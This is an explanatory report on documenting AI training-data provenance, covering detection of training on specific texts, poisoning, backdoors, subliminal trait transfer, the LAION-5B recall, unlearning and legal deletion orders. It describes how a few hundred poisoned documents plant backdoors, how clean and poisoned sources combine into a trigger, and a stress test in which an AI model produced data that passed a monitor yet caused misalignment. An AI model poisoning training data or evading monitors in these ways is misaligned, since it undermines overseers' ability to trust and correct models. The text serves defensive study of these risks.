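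*Dataset inference* adds up the weak signals from many texts to test whether a model predicts a suspect collection better than a comparable one that the developer didn't use. In the OLMo experiment, the test with the control model needed only 13 matched pairs to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With only the published version from before that training stage, it needed 87 pairs.

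M's customer is in the second position, because it can compare M with the existing model that the developer fine-tuned. If M behaved like OLMo, 87 posts from the undeclared folder and 87 similar unused posts would probably be enough to reveal the omission. The hard part is getting the unused posts, which have to come from the same forum because training on some documents also improves predictions of similar ones. In the experiment, predictions of scientific papers left out of the training data improved by almost twice as much as the extra improvement from training on a particular paper. Comparing forum posts with news articles could therefore make it look as if the developer had trained on posts it never used.

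Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods on 25 models under more realistic conditions. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. In the most favourable part of the study, where the right answer was known and the comparison texts were similar, the methods differed sharply:

| Method | What it compares | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | The suspect texts and real unused ones | 28 of 32 |
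| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The suspect texts and artificial ones | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | The model's confidence with and without another example from the dataset | 16 of 32 |

CoDeC answered "trained" every time, so it was right in half of the cases. LLM Dataset Inference did well here but gave false alarms when the two collections differed. The study counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection, so even with perfectly matched collections, a test would wrongly flag one honest developer in ten. That error rate may be acceptable for deciding whom to investigate, but hardly for a lawsuit.

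*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) showed that ordinary differences between blog posts could cause false accusations, and warned that a dishonest author could deliberately supply unsuitable comparison texts to frame a developer. Its solution is to train a small model on part of the collection and have it write artificial texts, which are meant to provide a fair comparison. Zarzecki and colleagues found that 2,000 texts were too few for this to work, so the method is unlikely to help with a folder of 500 posts.

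Many companies also don't let outsiders see the probabilities these tests need. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) uses only the model's written output. The tester fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect data and measures how much its answers change, because a model can quickly recover material it has partly forgotten. On a version of Pythia with 410 million parameters, this method reached an AUC of 0.979, compared with 0.789 for LLM Dataset Inference, which had to run without the probabilities it normally uses. The tester still needs permission to fine-tune the model and a set of unused texts for comparison.

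### Planting a marker

The news agency can avoid the search for comparison texts by preparing them in advance. Banaei and colleagues mention several earlier experiments with planted text, under names such as "canaries" and "copyright traps". The agency could do it like this:

1. It writes 1,000 unusual sentences of the same kind.
2. It picks one at random, puts it into some of its articles and keeps the other 999 secret.
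3. Later, it measures how well a suspect model predicts each of the 1,000 sentences.

If the developer never used those articles, the chosen sentence is no more likely than any other to rank first, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. This holds however odd the sentences are, because the agency chose which one to publish at random. To show that it didn't pick the sentence after seeing the results, the agency can publish a salted hash of the list and its choice beforehand.

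The method can't help with articles that are already online. A single short sentence leaves very little trace, so the agency would have to repeat it, probably more than the eight times that made whole papers detectable. Repetition makes the marker easier for a developer to filter out, but M's developer removes only exact copies of whole pages, so its filter would not remove a sentence that appears in many different articles.

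A positive result also doesn't identify who used the articles. The marker may have entered through a blog that copied them, or the existing model may have learned it before M's developer handled the file. Testing the existing model too would help show whether it had already learned the marker. A negative result proves even less, because each of these tests can miss data that a developer used.

### What a signature changes

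A signature doesn't stop the developer from leaving out the forum posts, but if the customer later finds them, the developer can't easily deny having approved the record. The customer then knows whom to sue, though whether the developer is liable depends on the law and on what it promised in the contract.

How much this deters a dishonest developer depends on the risk of getting caught. Suppose leaving out a source saves $1 million in licence fees and the chance of discovery is 10%. On a purely financial view, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to make honesty the better choice. Audits and planted markers raise the chance of discovery, which makes signatures more valuable.

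Signatures may also lead to more blank fields. A lawyer who reviews the record before it goes out will probably prefer "no assertion" to a licence that might be wrong. This is better than a false entry, but it leaves the customer with less information. A large customer can refuse records that omit information the developer must have, such as the names of direct suppliers.

Signatures also reduce honest mistakes, if the signer reads the record. A developer who signs a generator's output takes responsibility for anything the language model made up. Checking the output need not take long, since *AIGen* filled in only about 16 fields per project.

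## When the record is right and the data are bad

Suppose M's record lists every source, every description is accurate, and the developer and the news agency have each signed their part. M could still have learned from those sources to repeat falsehoods, treat some people unfairly or misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in a prompt.

### Honest mistakes

News agencies sometimes get stories wrong. If 1% of the agency's articles later need a correction, delivery 118 contains about 400 faulty ones, which the record correctly describes as licensed news. When the agency corrects an article, a hash check still accepts the faulty version and rejects the corrected one, because the correction changes the hash.

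Many datasets also contain labels, such as a note of what each photo shows. ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, is still a standard test for image recognition. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked its validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels from 2012 were wrong. They also found that 3.8% of the images show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. With the new labels, the scores of AI models that handle both text and images rose by 5–6%, so many of their right answers had been marked wrong under the old labels.

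ImageNet may be unusually bad. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten well-known test sets, and found that correcting the errors didn't change how the models ranked. But software can't reliably remove such errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) reports that the best automatic methods still miss up to 66% of them in datasets that mark the position of objects in photos. Volkov and colleagues argue that annotators discover many errors, and many unclear class definitions, only by doing the work again. A record signed in 2012 therefore couldn't have listed them, even as known unknowns.

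M's dialogues raise the same problem, since each AI-written reply is in effect a label for the question before it. A record that a named AI model wrote a reply is still accurate if the reply contains an invented date.

A dataset can be biased even if every statement in it is true. For example, if the agency reports on a certain neighbourhood only when somebody commits a crime there, M may learn to associate the neighbourhood with crime. The record shows that all the news came from one agency, which hints at the problem, but only someone who knows the agency could guess what is missing.

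Data can also be skewed in ways their collectors don't notice. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers fine-tuned a model on bird names without noticing that the names were archaic, and found by accident that the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even on unrelated subjects. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) traces the names to Audubon's *Birds of America*, published in 1838. An entry in the bill of materials with the book's date might have made somebody suspicious, although probably only in hindsight.

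### Poison that was there before the hash

*Data poisoning* means planting or altering training data to change how a model behaves. Safronov and colleagues list detecting poisoning as one use of TAIBOM, and say that model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX can't do this. For this, TAIBOM relies on the signed hash that each dataset carries.

The hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed. It will expose a swap if an attacker replaces articles in the developer's storage after the signing. But if the attacker edits a web page on 2 March and the developer crawls it on 3 March, the developer hashes the edited page, and every later check passes even though the data are poisoned. The same happens if somebody tampers with the pages between the crawl and the hashing, which is a good reason to hash data as they arrive.

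The claim is therefore true of tampering but not of poisoning in general. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) makes a similar claim in its title and also relies on cryptography to protect data integrity. Safronov and colleagues are more careful later in their paper, cautioning that "'Trusted' does not necessarily mean 'secure'". They explain that TAIBOM's guarantees assume, among other things, that the dataset providers are trustworthy. That is a large assumption for 100,000 web pages by unknown authors.

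TAIBOM can still help after something has gone wrong. If last month's version of M behaved well and this month's doesn't, the developer can compare the hashes of the two versions' datasets and concentrate on what changed. This helps only if the poison was introduced between the two versions and somebody has noticed the bad behaviour.

### A few hundred documents

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, so ordinary tests can easily miss it. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data to plant one, which would make large models harder to poison.

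*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor somewhat.

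The backdoor in the main experiments only made the models produce gibberish, and 13 billion parameters is small by today's standards. The number could well differ for subtler behaviour or much larger models. Even so, percentages seem a poor way to state how clean a source is. A supplier that promises 99.9% clean data can still include 100 bad pages in M's crawl, and ten million in a crawl of ten billion.

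A record that describes whole sources is unlikely to reveal a small number of poisoned pages. "100,000 web pages, crawled on 3 March" is equally accurate whether none of the pages are poisoned or 250 are. The G7's other elements for datasets, such as the licence, the collection method and the average length, would hardly change either. The hash would be different, but the developer has no clean copy of the crawl to compare it with. An entry for each page would not help at first, because the poisoned pages would have ordinary entries too.

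### Sources that pass alone and fail together

A developer who tests each source separately and records the results can still miss a problem that appears only when sources are combined. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on a set of poisoned examples, and it never answered in German. When they added clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained a particular name, and never if it didn't.

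Their explanation is that the clean examples supply a contrast, without which nothing in training would lead the model to connect the behaviour with the name. Unrelated clean data had much less effect, and usually none.

The effect also occurred with more worrying behaviour. Under one type of prompt, the share of misaligned answers (harmful or hostile ones, for example) was 6.7% after training on the poisoned examples alone and 15.7% after training on a mixture. Under an ordinary prompt, the share barely changed. Clarke and colleagues made the poisoned data themselves and tested only small models, almost always with a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, so it is unclear how often this would happen by accident or in a large model.

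If the result holds more widely, certifying each source separately doesn't show that the mixture is safe. A laboratory could test the web pages, the news articles and the dialogues one at a time and correctly sign a clean result for each, and M could still have a backdoor. The laboratory would have to test the merged dataset or M itself. To rebuild the mixture, it would need each source's share as well as the list of sources, because the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of poison. Neither SPDX nor CycloneDX has a field for shares.

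Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal a record's source, such as a tag naming the model that wrote it, before mixing data from different places, because such a feature could act as the trigger. They haven't tested this, but M's developer can keep origin labels out of the text that M learns from with little effort.

Screening the content doesn't catch all bad data either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which an AI model eventually produced training data that passed a monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

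### Traits that pass through unrelated text

M's 10,000 dialogues carry a further risk, because a model can pass on its traits through text unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes how Cloud's team told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. The team filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the lists. The copy chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour passed from one model to another in the same way, even after the team had removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

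Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences, which are closer to M's dialogues. They took a model that "loved" dolphins, had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, and discarded every paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Training a second copy of the model on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points. When the sentences were insults about dolphins, the preference still rose by 18 points. The effect was 11 points for eagles but small or absent for the other three animals they tried.

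A reader will find nothing wrong with such text, so the best clue is which model wrote it. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the generating model directly may still work where inspecting the content fails. If M's record names the model that wrote the dialogues, a customer can ask that model about its favourite animal, or about more serious matters, instead of searching 10,000 harmless-looking dialogues.

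The name also helps the customer judge the size of the risk. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the trait didn't pass between models with different base models in the original experiments. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found some transfer between such models, but it was weak. The customer should therefore check whether the dialogue-writing model and M share a base model, which is a simple backward search if the makers have disclosed both models' ancestry.

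Besides the model's name, the entry for the dialogues needs the exact version and the full instructions the developer gave the model, including any that don't appear in the finished text. The model with a preference for owls was an ordinary model given an extra instruction, so a customer who tested it without that instruction would have found no such preference.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider it fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, and mostly disappeared when the model's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues reject the conclusion that LoRA itself causes the effect. They adjusted the learning rate separately for each setting and found that limits on how freely a model can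 adapt tend to strengthen the effect. After training on about 26,000 lists from a model with a preference for cats, a fully fine-tuned model named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one with the smallest possible LoRA addition did so 87% of the time. Training on more data also strengthened the effect.

This is slightly bad news for M, since small developers often choose LoRA to save money, and it is another reason to record the fine-tuning method. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) mentions several early attempts to find the affected part of a dataset, so detection may improve, but for now the record of who wrote the text is easier to use.

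### Reading a sample

Suppose 250 of the 150,000 records are bad, or one in 600. An inspector can't read them all but could read a random sample. The formula for forged training steps also applies here. A sample of *n* records has about a (599/600)ⁿ chance of missing every bad one, so a sample of 300 has about a 39% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,800 records. At three minutes each, reading them would take 90 hours, which is feasible for a company but not for most customers.

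The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises a bad record on sight. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an annotator checked 30 images whose correct labels the researchers already knew, and accepted 29% of the wrong labels as correct. One person and 30 images give only a rough figure, and poison that somebody has disguised should be harder to spot than a wrong label. The sample has to grow accordingly:

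| Share of bad records that the inspector recognises | Chance of finding one in a sample of 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | 1,800 |
| 71%, like the annotator | 30% | 2,500 |
| 10% | 5% | 18,000 |
| None, as with subliminal learning | 0% | No sample is large enough |

Finding one bad record also doesn't reveal the other 249, but it gives the inspector something to search for, such as an odd phrase or a common source.

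### What provenance contributes

An accurate record gives a reader evidence about the quality of the data, though it can't show that they are good. The agency employs editors, publishes corrections and has a reputation to lose, so a claim in one of its articles is more likely to be true than the same claim on an anonymous page. For labels, it helps to know who made them and whether a second person checked them. This evidence is about the source as a whole and can mislead. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

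The inspector can also use provenance to decide where to look first. If the agency's articles seem safe and the bad records are probably all among the 100,000 web pages, a sample of about 1,200 pages gives the same 95% chance as 1,800 records from the whole dataset. If the origin labels show that 5,000 pages came from domains that recently changed owners, and the inspector is right to suspect them, 60 pages are enough. If the suspicion is wrong, those 60 pages will contain no bad records, so it is still worth reading a few records from everywhere else.

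A computer can do a similar search without anyone reading the data. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes grouping the data by recorded origin, such as the sensor or account that supplied them. The developer trains the model with and without each group, and drops the group if the model does better without it.

The origin labels matter even more when the developer has no trusted data to test on. In a small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, one source had poisoned both the training and test data. Removing the poison from only the training data appeared to make the model worse. Accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the poisoned test items now counted as mistakes. When they also removed that source's items from the test data, which they could do only because they had a record of which items came from the same source, accuracy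 rose to 93%.

The method has limits for M. It needs one extra training run per group, which is easy for three sources but impractical for thousands of websites. It was also designed to counter attackers who want to lower a model's overall accuracy, whereas a backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged until somebody uses the trigger. It might even flag the wrong source, because in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, removing the clean examples made the backdoor disappear.

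Narang and colleagues compare sources differently, by fine-tuning a separate model on each one and having the models write new training text together, keeping mainly what they agree on. They then train a fresh model on that text. They expect sources collected for the same purpose to share the useful skill but not each other's faults. In a test with two sources, both taught the habit of ending every answer with a joke, and each carried a hidden preference for a different animal. The final model kept 86% of the joke habit and almost none of the animal preferences.

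This requires knowing which source each example came from, so it doesn't work on a merged dataset without origin labels. It also requires several sources that teach the same thing. M's web pages, news articles and dialogues don't, so the developer would need a second news agency and a second dialogue-writing model, preferably one with a different base model. Narang and colleagues, who built their test datasets themselves, warn that sources can agree and still be wrong. For example, two news agencies can repeat the same false press release.

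The graph of sources is useful here too, because two datasets with different names may have a common ancestor, as open-instruct-v1 and alpaca do in self_instruct. If the record goes back far enough, the developer can see that two apparently independent suppliers copied from the same place and count them as one. The developer can't tell from the record that one person runs both suppliers unless somebody has checked who is behind the names on the signatures.

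## Finding and repairing what a withdrawn source has touched

When a source turns out to be bad or a supplier ends a licence, the developer has to work out what it made from that data. Factories kept bills of lots for this purpose, and the cough syrup plant could trace one lot of cherry flavouring to five product lots. A developer can search its own records in the same way, but repair is much harder because nobody can remove a single article from a trained model.

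### How a data recall works

A recall has four steps:

1. The supplier, or whoever found the defect, issues a notice that gives the source's name, version and hash, and the reason.
2. Each company that holds data searches its records forwards from that source.
3. It marks every dataset and model that may be affected.
4. It passes the notice to its customers, who search their own records.

The customers have to search too, because M's developer doesn't know what they have built from M. The marks could follow these rules:

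| Mark | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Contains it | A path leads from the source to the item, and every step on the path kept the withdrawn part |
| Possibly contains it | A path exists, but some step kept only a selection, or the record doesn't show what it kept |
| Unknown | No path exists, but the item has an ancestor with undisclosed sources |
| Does not contain it | No path exists, and the record marks every list of sources as complete |

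A model "contains" data if it was trained on that data. A notice also reaches more people than revoking a credential does, because only those who check the credential learn that it was revoked.

### Withdrawing the news licence

Suppose the agency ends its licence for delivery 118, and M's record has one entry per source. A search of the record takes seconds and shows that the merged dataset and M both contain the delivery. It is unknown whether the existing model or the dialogue-writing model does. The crawled pages may contain some of the articles, since the developer removed only exact copies and a blog may have posted an edited one. If each record in the dataset has an origin label, the developer can remove all 40,000 of the delivery's articles from the dataset.

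With an entry for each article, the agency can send 40,000 hashes and the developer can compare them with everything it holds. This finds the same articles, plus any exact copies in datasets whose makers did not record the source. It works only if both sides hash the text the same way, without salts.

The difference is larger when the agency withdraws only part of the delivery. Suppose 300 of the articles came from freelancers who never agreed to AI training, and the developer also has a test set of 200 articles drawn at random from the delivery.

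| Item | One entry per source | One entry per article |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset of 150,000 records | Contains some of the 300, but the record can't show which | Contains all 300, at known positions |
| Test set of 200 articles | Possibly contains some (a 78% chance of at least one) | A definite yes or no |
| M | Trained on the delivery | Trained on the 300, which were 0.2% of its records |

With the coarser record, the developer has to either discard the whole delivery or get the text of the 300 articles from the agency and search for it.

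Without records, someone has to find the affected models by reading. Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, looked for medical models built on questionable sources. They found PLIP, a model for reading images of tissue samples, and at least four published models that depend on it. The search took more than 60 hours, with at least two hours of reading for each model they checked.

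### The recall of LAION-5B

One of PLIP's sources was LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image links. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search of that list for child sexual abuse images. Thiel used exact and perceptual hashes to check for matches in databases of known images, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find images not yet in any database. The search produced 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. The true number was probably higher, because the investigators checked only part of the dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023).

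LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It had no list of users, so it could do little more than appeal publicly. Knowing Machines, a research project, counted 1,331 citations of the paper that introduced the dataset, but a company can train on a dataset without citing anything. That paper, *LAION-5B* (2022), advised people who found sensitive images of themselves to ask the website hosting the images to delete them, after which they would drop out of the dataset automatically. However, this only affects future downloads, and anyone who has already downloaded the images still has them.

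The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* also notes that cleaning a dataset or stopping its spread is hard when no central body hosts the data. Older withdrawals had similar problems. After Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photos, researchers found 21 projects on GitHub that still used it. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four as of December 2022.

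In August 2024 LAION reissued the list without the 2,236 links that matched child protection organisations' hash lists. The three sets of matches it reports add up to 2,861, so 625 were presumably repeats. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to known abuse images and says that estimates of many thousands are therefore wrong. But exact hashes miss known images that a website has resized, and the lists don't include images that nobody has reported.

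LAION also had to help people clean their old copies without telling them which links were illegal. It removed about 65 million entries, mostly ones that a filter had scored as unsafe and whose text looked suspicious. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete whatever the new list lacks, which removes around 1% of the dataset. Only about one in 29,000 of the deleted entries is a suspected abuse image, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones they are.

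Removing 65 million entries from 5.8 billion should leave about 5.7 billion, but LAION reports a new total of 5.5 billion. A count at each step would show where the difference arose.

### The models already trained on it

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) lists Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen as image generators whose makers disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. Since each used only a part, an outsider would have to mark all three as possibly trained on the abuse images. By 2024, even this much information was harder to find. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), the model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data", so an outsider can't tell from it whether the model was trained on LAION-5B.

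The word "possibly" can describe very different levels of risk. PLIP's makers used 32,000 images from LAION-5B, and Wang and colleagues warn that these may have included abuse images. If the makers had picked the images at random, the chance of including at least one of the 2,236 links would have been about 1.2%. They were presumably looking for tissue samples, so the real chance was probably lower. With a hash of each image in the training set, they could have checked in minutes.

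The Stanford report recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the investigators considered the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway, which hosted it there, removed it the day before LAION announced the cleaned list. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that a researcher had asked Runway about the model days earlier and Runway called the removal a planned retirement of unmaintained models.

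Other users have re-uploaded the model that Runway removed. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page offers an archive copy, and its *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes a mirror. A search by hash would find an identical copy but miss one converted to another format.

A bill of lots would have helped most in this recall between the notice and the repair. Each maker could have compared the images it downloaded with the hash lists instead of guessing from a dataset's name. Searching by hash would also have found the same images in other collections. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both draw on the same web crawl, but a search for the name "LAION-5B" would not lead to it. A bill of lots wouldn't have kept the abuse images out, and outsiders would have learned nothing from it about a model whose maker kept the bill secret.

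### Why deleting the files is not enough

A company with a flawed software library can install a corrected version, and the flaw is gone. A model keeps no separate copy of each source. At every training step, the program adjusts the weights slightly:

```
new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient(old weights, batch)
```

The *gradient* shows how the model's error on a batch of records changes with each weight, and it depends on the current weights. If M trained for 1,500 steps and a withdrawn article was used in step 300, the remaining 1,200 steps started from weights that the article had changed. Even if the developer had saved the adjustment from step 300, subtracting it would leave the article's influence on every later step.

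The effect of a small number of records is also hard to determine. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, concludes that the abuse images didn't necessarily change the models' output drastically but probably had some influence. A model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex, so removing the abuse images wouldn't make it safe.

### Retraining

The surest repair is to train again without the withdrawn data. M's developer would return to the existing model and fine-tune it on the remaining 110,000 records. If the withdrawn articles were of average length, this would take about 73% of the original computing time. The result would be a different model, so it would also need new safety tests.

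If the developer reruns the whole pipeline without delivery 118, copies of the withdrawn articles will return to the dataset. In the original run, the deduplication step removed blog pages that were exact copies of the articles. Without the articles, that step has nothing to compare the pages with, so they stay in the dataset under the blogs' addresses. The developer should therefore keep the hashes of the withdrawn articles as a blocklist after deleting the text.

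Retraining M does not remove the influence of the agency's archive if the existing model also learned from it. Only the existing model's maker can remove that influence, and doing so may require repeating a training run on ten trillion tokens, about 90,000 times as many as in M's remaining data.

Developers can prepare for withdrawals by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. If a record is withdrawn, they then need to retrain only the model that learned from it. Data from the same source should be kept together, because if it were shuffled across all the parts, withdrawing the source would mean retraining every model. However, each model will usually be weaker because it learns from less data. For fine-tuning, developers can do something similar with LoRA. If they have kept M's small added matrices separate from the original weights,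 they can discard those matrices and train new ones without the withdrawn data.

### Unlearning

*Unlearning* methods try to remove the influence of some data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A typical method trains the model to predict the withdrawn text badly, while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. This can take a tiny fraction of the computing time needed for retraining, which makes it attractive for large base models.

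A model may stop producing a text but retain what it learned from it. By 2025 researchers had recovered supposedly unlearned material by briefly training models on related text, and also by storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation). The second result is a problem for M because many users run quantised copies. Backdoors can also be hard to remove. Those that Souly and colleagues planted partly survived further training on clean data.

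Checking whether unlearning has worked is nearly as hard as doing it. The natural check is to compare the model with one retrained without the data, but a developer who had the retrained model wouldn't need unlearning. Failing to detect a single document is weak evidence that the model has unlearned it, because in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, most documents that the model had trained on went undetected even without unlearning. The agency could get stronger evidence by testing hundreds of its articles together against similar ones that M never saw.

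Retraining M is cheap enough that unlearning makes little sense. For a large base model, unlearning may be a reasonable stopgap until the next full training run, but it doesn't justify changing the model's mark from "contains" to "does not contain."

### Orders to delete data and models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice to the FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. The order covered algorithms "that originated, in whole or in part, from" those data.

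In January 2021, the FTC settled with the photo app Everalbum. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* explains that the FTC accused the company of, among other things, keeping users' photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the improperly obtained photos, the facial measurements computed from them, and any model developed even partly with them. It had 90 days to delete the models. A year later, under a new name, the company reported to the FTC that it had done so.

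"In whole or in part" sets no minimum, so the wording covers a model trained on even one of the photos. An order with this wording for the news articles would cover all of M. It would also be easiest to enforce against a developer with good records, because the records would prove the connection, while a developer without them could say it doesn't know. That gives a company with doubtful data a reason not to keep records.

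The FTC may be moving away from this remedy. In March 2026, a commissioner called such deletions "the more extreme measures", according to Hughes and Whitford (2026) in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. That month the agency settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given about 3 million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in 2014. The order bars OkCupid from misrepresenting how it collects and discloses personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026).

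Clarifai deleted the photos 12 years after receiving them, although the FTC didn't accuse it of wrongdoing. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on the photos. It did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long they had been in use. Clarifai also said it hadn't shared the data with third parties, but that statement doesn't cover what customers had built with the models.

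### The Anthropic authors' settlement

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) treats data and models very differently.

The agreement requires Anthropic to destroy the downloaded files and every copy that originates from them, then certify this in writing to the authors' lawyers. Anthropic may keep the copies it made by scanning books, even if they are of the same titles. It may be impossible to tell from a plain text file whether it came from a scan or a download, so Anthropic can comply only if it knows where each copy came from.

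The agreement does not require Anthropic to delete any models. In it, Anthropic states that no part of either library was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially. The statement does not cover models that it never released. Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) has a headline saying that Anthropic used the books to train Claude, its commercial model, which is hard to reconcile with the statement. The authors' lawyers saw extensive evidence before they settled, but other people have to rely on Anthropic's statement.

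One author asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to order the deletion of AI models. In its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, issued on 20 July 2026, the court replied that this went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it.

The deadline for destroying the files was 30 days after the final judgment, but any legal duty to preserve evidence takes priority. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals, as well as new lawsuits by about 100 authors and publishers who had left the settlement, so the exception may matter.

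The settlement also shows how well a recall can work when items have proper identifiers. The parties listed 482,460 works, each with a copyright registration number and an ISBN or Amazon number. Notices reached potential owners of 99.5% of these works. Books without these numbers are not on the list, but their owners keep the right to sue. Most web pages have no comparable number, so M's developer would struggle to notify the owners of its 100,000 pages.

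### No public list of defective datasets

Software developers can look up known flaws in CVE, a public catalogue that numbers each flaw. Tools compare such catalogues with a program's list of components and warn the developer about matches. Datasets seem to have no comparable catalogue in wide use, so a developer may learn of a defect in a dataset only from the news.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed *unified model records*, which list the models and datasets behind each model in a machine-readable form. A central index would warn the people responsible for a model when somebody flags one of its ancestors. The index had just over 50 records at the time, while Hugging Face now hosts millions of models.

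Other registers cover parts of the problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, whose entries include *OkCupid Settles FTC Case Over Unauthorized Sharing of User Photos* (2026). The monitor is organised by event, so a developer would have to recognise its own data in a news summary. The list of works in the Anthropic settlement is closer to a recall notice, and anyone can search it by title or number. But the administrator does not publish the full list, so it is impractical for another AI company to check a large collection of books against it.

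LAION has suggested a shared initiative to give dataset makers access to hashes of illegal images, mixed with many irrelevant hashes so that nobody could use the list to find the images. Disclosing defects in datasets often requires similar care, because a public notice that certain records contain private medical details would make those details easier to find.

A dataset can also be defective for one user and fine for another. The agency's withdrawal affects only companies that relied on its licence, and leaked test questions matter mainly to people who use that test. An entry in a public database would therefore have to specify which users are affected, along with the dataset's version, the hashes that are safe to publish and any corrected release. TAIBOM already lets an outside laboratory sign a claim that a dataset is poisoned, but someone still has to collect such claims in one place.

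The database would also need rules about when to disclose a problem. Researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the maintainer privately and allow time for a fix. LAION complains that it first heard about the Stanford findings from Bloomberg, one day before publication, although the investigators had known of the problem for weeks or months. However, 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such images as early as 2021.

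## Who has to disclose, and what may stay secret

M's developer can run a recall without showing anyone else the record. The customer and the news agency would rather read it themselves, but their access depends on the law and their contracts. As of December 2026, several rules make developers describe their training data, but none of the main ones in the EU or the US requires a record that an outsider could check with hashes and signatures.

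### Documentation for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires the most from providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These providers must prepare the technical documentation described in Annex IV, which includes a general description of the training datasets, their provenance and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected them, and how it labelled and cleaned them.

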